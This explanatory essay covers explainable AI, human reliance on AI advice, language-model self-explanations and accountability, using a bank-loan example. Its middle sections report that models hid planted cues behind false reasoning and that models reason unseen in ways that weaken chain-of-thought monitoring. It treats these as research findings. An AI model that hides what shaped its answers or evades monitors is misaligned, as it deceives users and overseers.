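The large effect in the first row shows that people understood the simple model better. But they didn't follow it any more closely, although that would have helped them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists average errors from this work of $331,000 for people alone, $200,000 for the model alone and $232,000 for people with the model's help.

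In the first experiment, people also rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the eight-feature black box. Their estimates showed no sign of this extra confidence, and the difference in ratings wasn't significant in the second experiment.

The inflated prediction in the last row was for an apartment the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, which brings the prediction to $1,516,000. People who had a model guessed too high compared with people who had none, and those with clear models stayed closest to the bad prediction. The published variances imply a gap of roughly $37,000 in the first experiment, which is modest but the opposite of what supporters of transparency would expect. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms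 had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People with clear models made larger errors on it, but the difference in how far they departed from the model's prediction wasn't significant.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure from research on advice-taking:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight again did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box a "human expert" instead of a model also made no significant difference.

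This time, people with clear models were no worse than others at correcting the large errors. They had estimated every price before they saw any model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why that might matter. One is information overload, because people who are busy with a formula may not notice that an apartment has a strange number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, in which people make estimates closer to a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess about the model's output while they estimated the price. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed that output accurately, so for the odd apartments the number in front of them was far too high. If anchoring is the explanation, a good mental model of the software may itself have led people to repeat some of the software's error.

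The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested overload directly. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message warning them that two apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the bad predictions than people with the black box, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With it, the two groups did not differ significantly.

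The effect persisted without participants' own guesses, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation. The result is consistent with overload but doesn't prove it. Some people may have noticed the bathrooms but assumed the sensible-looking formula would account for them, and a warning would help those people too. For the odder apartment, there was still a gap of about 0.16 with the warning, so the effect may have shrunk rather than disappeared. A bank copying the warning would also need a way to identify unusual files.

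The participants were lay people working with one kind of model on one kind of task, and loan officers might do better. The researchers also note that they used the formula themselves to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, then invented apartments to exploit this. So a readable model helped people find its faults when they had time to study it, as an auditor would, but not when they were deciding one case after another.

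### Knowing how a model works and knowing when it fails

Knowing where a system goes wrong is probably the part of a user's mental model that helps most in deciding when to overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. To study how people learn this boundary, they used an online game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's advice when it was right and lost 16 cents for accepting it when it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button gave the right answer but earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns an average of 0.04*p* − 0.16(1 − *p*) dollars, which is above zero only when *p* is above 80%.

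Nobody explained how Marvin worked, but workers learned from their losses. In one game, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern than when they followed two, and generally less when the objects had more features. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, workers hardly improved.

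This kind of learning is harder than it looks in the game. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Workers also got immediate feedback and could press a button to get the right answer, whereas a loan officer has no such button and may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Druce and colleagues found something similar in a combat game, where they had planted faults in the AI. One fault made its troops stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models were better at choosing when to switch the AI on. They could also work around a fault, for instance by luring enemies out of that corner. This is good evidence for the fourth claim, but it comes from people who understood a specific rule about when the AI would fail.

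What users have learned about a system can go out of date when developers update it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses this problem. Related experiments by the same group found that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if the new version fails on cases where the old one was reliable.

Users don't have to discover all this for themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases. The bank could tell its officers that the model is often wrong about people who have just moved house. The officers could act on this without knowing how the model calculates its output.

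### Explanations in human-AI teams

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies that found explanations helpful had mostly used an AI far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Explanations had raised the team's score, but the AI still scored higher alone.

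They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews. People earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do just by following the AI. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which for the reviews were words or phrases that LIME or a human expert had picked out.

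On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%. On the other tasks, teams also beat both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve their scores. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Even experts' explanations didn't significantly improve scores.

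*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) also found that people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, and that explanations did not significantly affect this ability. Cau and Spano compared local and global explanations in two studies, one on loan approval. In both studies, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of the results.

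Two reviews pool many such experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
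| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The AI's explanations had no significant effect, but the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, and an AI with 73% accuracy, for several tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% the AI scored by itself. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will keep people in control of very capable systems, because people are least able to judge advice on the tasks where the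 AI is furthest ahead of them.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. In a comparison involving 7,706 participants, AI advice with explanations improved task performance only slightly more than AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (a list of features, a counterfactual or a set of examples) made no significant difference.

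Experiments that change how people use explanations suggest that the average effect is near zero because explanations help in some situations and do harm in others, rather than because they never do much.

### Making people think before they follow

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. To interrupt this habit, the researchers tried three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that push people to think while they are deciding. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

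The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, and its advice always came with an explanation. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Advice and explanation with a forcing step |
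|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did far better on the questions it got wrong. Because the overall scores were nearly equal, the forcing steps must have made people do a little worse when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. A hospital might accept that trade-off if following wrong advice is much more dangerous than ignoring right advice.

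People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who trusted the AI more also made more mistakes by following it. Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others on the whole task, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

Every participant who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people were thinking harder about the explanation or about the meal. The third apartment experiment suggests that they may have been thinking harder about the meal, since people in that experiment caught more errors when they made their own estimates first.

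### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, rather than out of laziness or bias. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip the check. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

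Explanations made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily. They reduced it in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because they took a lot of effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

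These experiments show that explanations can improve reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. The path amounts to a proof of the answer, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. LIME's list of weights doesn't prove that an answer is right or ensure that a wrong one has a visible fault, even when the list is faithful to the model.

Fok and Weld argue that, as a general rule, explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, people with explanations didn't achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people shown only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, explanations led to complementary performance, and these are exactly the five in which Fok and Weld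 judge that people could check the answer, for example by reading a passage that contained it.

The pattern is striking, but the two researchers already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. One of the five, a quiz study, is also doubtful because Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a case where the AI alone did better than the person and AI together.

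If the rule is right, it weakens the link between the third and fourth claims. Someone who can trace a path to the exit doesn't need to know how the software found it, and Fok and Weld consider fidelity largely irrelevant to such decisions. The maze experiments therefore show better reliance without a better mental model of the AI. In the apartment experiments, participants' mental models improved but their reliance did not.

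Understanding seems to improve reliance when it helps people recognise a particular mistake. An explanation can do this if it lets them check the answer with less effort than doing the task themselves. Knowing the system's weak spots can also help if its errors follow a simple pattern. In either case, people need enough time and reason to check, and enough skill to find a better answer after rejecting the AI's.

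Lending meets these conditions only in part. If the explanation gives an unpaid debt as the main reason for a refusal, the officer can look up whether the applicant has since paid it and catch an error in the record. The officer can't check whether the applicant would repay the new loan, because the bank can find that out only by making the loan.

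## When a language model explains itself

The loan officer needs separate software such as LIME to get reasons from the bank's classifier. If the bank used a language model to review applications, she could ask it why it recommended a refusal. She would get a fluent answer in seconds and could ask follow-up questions, which she can't do with a list of weights.

However, the answer would be more generated text, not a measurement of the model. LIME measures how the classifier responds to altered files, whereas a language model generates text piece by piece, each based on the text before it. When the officer asks why, the model generates a likely continuation of the file, its own recommendation and her question. It does not process the file again without the debt or look up which calculations led to the refusal. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out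 that developers train these models to imitate how humans explain human decisions. Human loan officers often cite unpaid debts, so the model may well cite one too, whatever led to its recommendation.

The model's explanation may still be true. The same network produced both the recommendation and the explanation, so some information about how it reached the recommendation could carry over into the explanation. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

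### Answers, written reasoning and internal analysis

People use the word "explanation" for three quite different things:

- *An answer to "why?"* is a post-hoc explanation. The model generates it after the decision, so it can't have influenced the decision.
- *A chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates the answer from a text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer.
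- *An analysis of the model's internals* comes from researchers. They might switch off a group of neurons and see whether the recommendation changes. This is a measurement, but someone has to interpret it, and a bank's customers can't make one themselves.

Chen and colleagues found that a chain of thought was not substantially better than an explanation given after the answer at helping people predict the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models. They had expected it to be more informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found no clear advantage either. Written reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out other things that influenced it.

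### Planting a cue

A prose explanation's fidelity is hard to test. Researchers can calculate what LIME's formula predicts for any file, but a paragraph about the applicant's debt doesn't yield a definite prediction. So they often introduce a cause of the model's answer themselves and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning.

Researchers could give the bank's model two copies of one loan application, the second with an added line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model consistently recommends granting the loan without the line and refusing it with the line, the line must have changed the recommendation. A chain of thought that discusses only the applicant's debt would then be leaving out something that affected the result. The usual score is the percentage of cases influenced by a cue, such as this line, in which the chain of thought mentions the cue.

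*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how language models explain their answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning didn't mention the added text.

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave similar cues to two newer models. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used the cue, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the cues pointed to. The models often gave false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the cues.

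More recent scores are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The apparent progress may come from differences between the studies, because DeepSeek R1 was in both and scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Unless the two teams used different versions of R1, the difference must come from the questions, the cues or the scoring. Scoring alone can change the results a lot. When another language model judged the reasoning in *Lie to Me*, a large OLMo model scored 81.0% and a smaller one 56.9%. A two-stage scoring procedure reversed their order, giving the large model 71.9% and the smaller one 80.2%. It also raised the average for all 12 models to 82.6%. These percentages depend on the method as well as the model, so it makes little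 sense to compare them across studies.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the cue, because the cue may work by changing the steps the model writes. For example, the line about the branch manager might lead the model to write a harsher assessment of the debt, which then leads to the refusal. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the cue passed other tests of fidelity. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but the applicant would still want to know that the manager's expectation had affected her case.

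The test may also be becoming less useful. It works only if cues change a model's answers, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often as models improve. If a model ignores planted cues, researchers have nothing to score, but its explanations may still omit the things that do influence its answers.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

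One reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative is getting weaker, namely that models have needed it. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, at least some of the work of solving it has to appear in the text.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this finding as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill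 and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Chains of thought will probably continue to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which is what developers are trying to achieve anyway. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers expect the decline in usefulness too, but they call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies.

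None of this shows that a model's written reasoning is false. But a loan decision based on a few facts is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could probably reach the decision without writing anything, so the bank can't assume that the written steps were necessary.

Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at spotting problems. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, a language model acting as a monitor missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't said how many cases this comparison included or why the monitor did worse. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped reveal problems that the actions alone didn't.

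### Predicting the answer to a related question

Chen and colleagues judged self-explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well they let people predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has given the reader a wrong mental model of the system, even though "no" is correct.

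An explanation can be factually sound and still mislead users about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions for each explanation. Crowd workers then used the explanation to infer how the model that gave it would answer, skipping any question on which it gave no guidance. The share of correct inferences, called precision, was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation. Developers often train models on people's approval, which could make explanations more convincing without helping people predict the model's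 answers any better.

The 80% is hard to interpret because nobody made the same predictions without the explanations. People might have done nearly as well by assuming the model would answer correctly.

Mayne and colleagues added this comparison, and their results are the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain real information. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Most descriptions came from real datasets, and one set came from moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a related case, once with the model's explanation and once without it. The related case differed from the original in one or two facts.

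The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanations, and *A*₁ is their accuracy with them. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the predictors have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 33%. A negative score means the explanations misled them.

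Explanations from all 18 models made their answers easier to predict. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For one Qwen model with an NSG of 35.6%, even the best possible predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

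Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, in that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. In the income-prediction task, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mostly have trouble describing complicated judgements and aren't hiding bias.

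They also tested whether a model has any special knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
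| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better every time, which suggests that they contain some information another model lacks. But the other model's explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Those explanations may well have been accurate, since models trained on similar text could easily judge cases for similar reasons. Even so, most of the gain came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself.

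*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested explanations from a small and a large Qwen model, using five language models as predictors. At first, the explanations didn't help. After the researchers trained the Qwen models further, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. This was because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer, and these claims were often wrong.

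The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks, as the later one suggests. Mayne and colleagues used cases very similar to loan files, with a few facts about a person and a yes-or-no answer, so their positive result is more relevant to the bank. It is weaker evidence about longer or more open-ended work.

### People gain more confidence than accuracy

Language models made the predictions in both of these studies, so the results don't show whether explanations help people. Hong and Roth also tested people, asking 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The language models in the table are two judges that did a similar task with explanations from three models, including GPT-4.

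| Predictor | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | About 31 points |
| Stronger language model | About 15 points |
| People | 2 points |

People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across 350 follow-up questions, that is about seven more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of that rise may have come from seeing the questions a second time, since no group repeated the task without explanations.

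The volunteers' comments help show when explanations work. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. They did badly when it contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

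This study is small and tested an old model, but it raises doubt about whether language models can stand in for people. On the questions that both answered, the language-model judge agreed with the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random yes-or-no answers. Ordinary users may therefore not get the gains that Mayne and colleagues found.

Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A well-meaning bank could easily cause the same unwarranted confidence by asking its model for fuller reasons.

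### Generalising from one answer

Most users see a model get something right or wrong and form a view of what else it can do, without studying explanations closely. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call this the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected 19,000 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent ways that software can predict.

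Language models don't succeed and fail in the pattern that people expect. For example, a loan officer who sees a model summarise a complicated contract correctly may assume that it can also add up an applicant's monthly payments. That would be a reasonable assumption about a colleague, but if it is wrong about the model, the summary has led her to rely on the model where it is weak.

Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to use them for, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. People avoid using a poor model for anything important, but they may trust a better one more than they should. The models they tested are now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but users still have to know where those mistakes occur.

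### A model that teaches its user

If people misjudge language models, the models might be able to correct them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models help people understand them through conversation. Been Kim, who wrote the 2017 paper on interpretability with Doshi-Velez, wrote this one with colleagues at Google DeepMind. The model would maintain what older work called a user model, keeping track of what the user knows and where she is confused. It would use this to improve her mental model, offering help without waiting for a question and adjusting its explanations as she learns.

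At the bank, such a system might detect that the officer thinks every applicant with a debt gets refused. It could then show her an application it would approve despite a debt, and prompt her to work out why. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' advice that explanations should help people work a system out for themselves. Kim and colleagues also hope that models could teach experts ideas that no human has yet had. They imagine a chess program that gives a player puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone and guides the player through them.

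They don't report an experiment, and they admit that one would be difficult because every conversation would go differently and the user's replies would be part of the method under test. They suggest measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster.

One objection is that the model's explanations may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable if a model is deceptive, and that inspecting its internals may be better when the stakes are high. They argue that most advanced models don't yet show severe deception consistently, so people should learn as much as they can now. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internals, and check whether its explanations match the changes.

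This reply deals with dishonest teachers better than with mistaken ones. A model can be fully cooperative and still give a false account of why it refused a loan. Tailoring explanations to what the officer finds clear might make this worse, by making them more convincing without making them more accurate.

The officer can check some of the model's explanation. If it attributes the refusal to the debt, she can resubmit the file several times with only the debt removed and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests the stated reason, but it won't reveal an influence that she hasn't mentioned and the explanation omits, such as a line about what the branch manager expects.

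## How an explanation can support accountability

The last of the five claims for explainable AI is that explanations help people hold a system's owner to account. Suppose the loan applicant learns that her house move counted against her in the bank's model, and a check confirms it. This helps her only if somebody can make the bank answer for the decision.

### What accountability is

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens, a professor of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I made landowners in England give a count of what they owned. Today it usually refers to citizens holding authorities to account, but people also use it loosely for good conduct in general. Bovens thinks the loose sense makes it nearly impossible to establish whether a particular organisation is accountable. He defines accountability as a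 relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

| Element | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The bank, and somebody entitled to question it, such as an ombudsman or a court |
| An obligation | The bank has to respond, and can't just say whatever suits it |
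| Explanation and justification | Why it refused this woman, and why that was right |
| Questions | The ombudsman asks why a house move should count |
| Judgement | The ombudsman finds that the refusal was or wasn't fair |
| Possible consequences | The bank may have to reconsider, pay compensation or suffer bad publicity |

The applicant's role is less obvious. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), someone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs to the forum and may demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead treats the public as a third party, alongside the operators of a system and their regulators. The three-party version seems more realistic for a loan applicant, who can ask the bank questions but usually needs someone more powerful to make it act.

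Transparency isn't enough for accountability. The bank could publish hundreds of pages about its model without anyone having the job of reading them or the right to question their contents. Bovens still regards openness as a very important prerequisite, because it may give a forum the information it needs.

Responsibility is broader than accountability. It can mean a duty to make sure something goes well or blame when it goes badly, and an engineer can feel responsible for a model without having to answer to anybody. Liability is a legal duty to pay or make amends, and it doesn't always depend on reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of strict liability in US product law. Someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages however the manufacturer arrived at the design, so the manufacturer's explanation is irrelevant. An actor can also be accountable to a forum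 that has no power to punish it. Many ombudsmen can't impose formal sanctions but are still good at getting people redress, which is why Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than sanctions. In his view the consequences only have to be possible, though without that possibility the bank would just be sharing information.

LIME's list of weights supplies only part of one element in the table. It describes how the model responded to the applicant's file, but the bank has to account for its own conduct, including choosing the model, setting the cut-off and allowing house moves to count. The list also contains no justification. "The house move contributed 0.52" may be true, but it is no reason to think people who move house are bad borrowers.

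### What an explanation has to answer

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examined when US law requires explanations from people and whether AI systems could provide the same kind. They concluded that this is generally feasible, though sometimes burdensome, because the law doesn't require much detail about mechanism. Explaining an AI system's decision doesn't require knowing the flow of bits through it, just as a court can learn why a loan officer refused someone without a record of the signals in her neurons.

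What people usually want to know is how far a particular input influenced the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- *What were the main factors?* This helps when a factor must or must not count, such as race in a criminal prosecution. For the applicant, the factors were the unpaid debt and the house move.
- *Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* This helps when information has both proper and improper uses. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.5, removing either the debt or the house move would have got her the loan.
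- *Why did similar cases get different decisions, or different cases the same one?* This tests whether the bank is consistent. A customer with the same debt may have got a loan because he hadn't moved house.

Anyone who can run the model on altered files can answer all three questions without seeing its internal workings. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that this should ease companies' fears for their trade secrets. For the same reason, a bank can't reasonably refuse to explain a decision just because its model is complicated.

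### When people can reasonably demand one

Explanations take time that people could spend on something else. It wouldn't be sensible, for example, to build a toaster that explains why it stopped toasting. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation when three conditions hold. First, the decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Second, knowing whether the decision was a mistake would be useful, because somebody could compensate the victim or decide better next time. Third, there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may look wrong, as when a lender never checked an applicant's credit report, or the outcome may be baffling, as when two apparently identical applicants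 get different answers. The decision-maker may also have the power and the incentive to benefit at other people's expense. These conditions are matters of degree, so people may demand an explanation on weaker suspicion when the harm is serious.

A loan refusal affects someone other than the bank, and the bank can reverse it. The bigger problem is that the applicant needs grounds for suspicion before she can demand an explanation. If the bank tells her only that it refused the loan, she won't know that the model used her house move, so she may have no reason to suspect anything until she gets the explanation.

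Distrust of the decision-maker or statistical evidence can be reason enough to demand an explanation, even if nothing about the individual case looks odd. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some areas of US law, including housing and employment, a decision-maker must explain itself if there is evidence that its process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender.

### Explanation, statistics and proof

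Statistics can also hold a system's owner to account directly, and so can mathematical proof. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare both with explanation.

| Tool | What it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Goals that nobody can fully specify, and decisions that may rest on wrong inputs | Why the bank refused one applicant | It takes engineering effort and may rule out a more accurate model |
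| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can define and count, if they can afford to wait for some bad ones | Whether a bank approves more men than women when other factors are equal | It can't settle whether one particular decision was wrong |
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems and solutions that people can state completely in formal terms | Encryption, or a lottery that follows a fixed procedure | Few real problems qualify |

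A guarantee can make an explanation unnecessary. Nobody can give a meaningful reason why a lottery picked a certain ticket, but if its operators can prove that it followed the agreed procedure, the losers have no grounds for complaint. A bank could get a limited guarantee by building a model in which extra income can never raise the probability of refusal. But it couldn't prove that the model is fair without a definition of fairness, and the lack of one is an example of the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim gave as the reason for wanting explanations.

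A more serious gap is that explanations of individual decisions can miss discrimination that shows up only in aggregate. Suppose a fifth of the applicants in each of two ethnic groups have unpaid debts, but 30% of one group have recently moved house, compared with 10% of the other. If debts and house moves are unrelated, the bank's model, which refuses people who have both, will turn down 6% of the first group and 2% of the second. Every refused applicant could receive the same true explanation, "an unpaid debt and a recent house move", and none of them would learn that one group was being refused three times as often. Changing the ethnic group in a single applicant's file to test the model wouldn't reveal this either, because ethnic group isn't one of the model's inputs.

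Somebody has to count the decisions to find a pattern in them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a US case in which a regulator worked out from the pattern of a company's hiring decisions that its software was rejecting older applicants.

Counting has the opposite limitation, because the figures of 6% and 2% show a gap but not its cause. Explanations of the individual refusals would soon point to the house move, and an ombudsman could then ask the bank whether moving house makes people less likely to repay. Explanations and statistics therefore work better together. If a bank offers only explanations, it leaves out the statistics, which are the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

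### What the bank has to keep

A loan officer can usually say afterwards why she turned someone down, although people are known to be inaccurate about their own reasons. An AI system doesn't store information about its decisions unless its designers build it to. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want designers to keep enough data from each decision for someone to reconstruct and test it later.

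For the bank, that means the applicant's file as it stood on the day of the decision, the model's output and the model version that produced it. If the bank retrains its model in March and a customer refused in January complains in June, tests on the current model will not explain the refusal, because an earlier version produced it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's definition to record-keeping and finds that records of any kind can support accountability if they help an organisation give its account to a forum.

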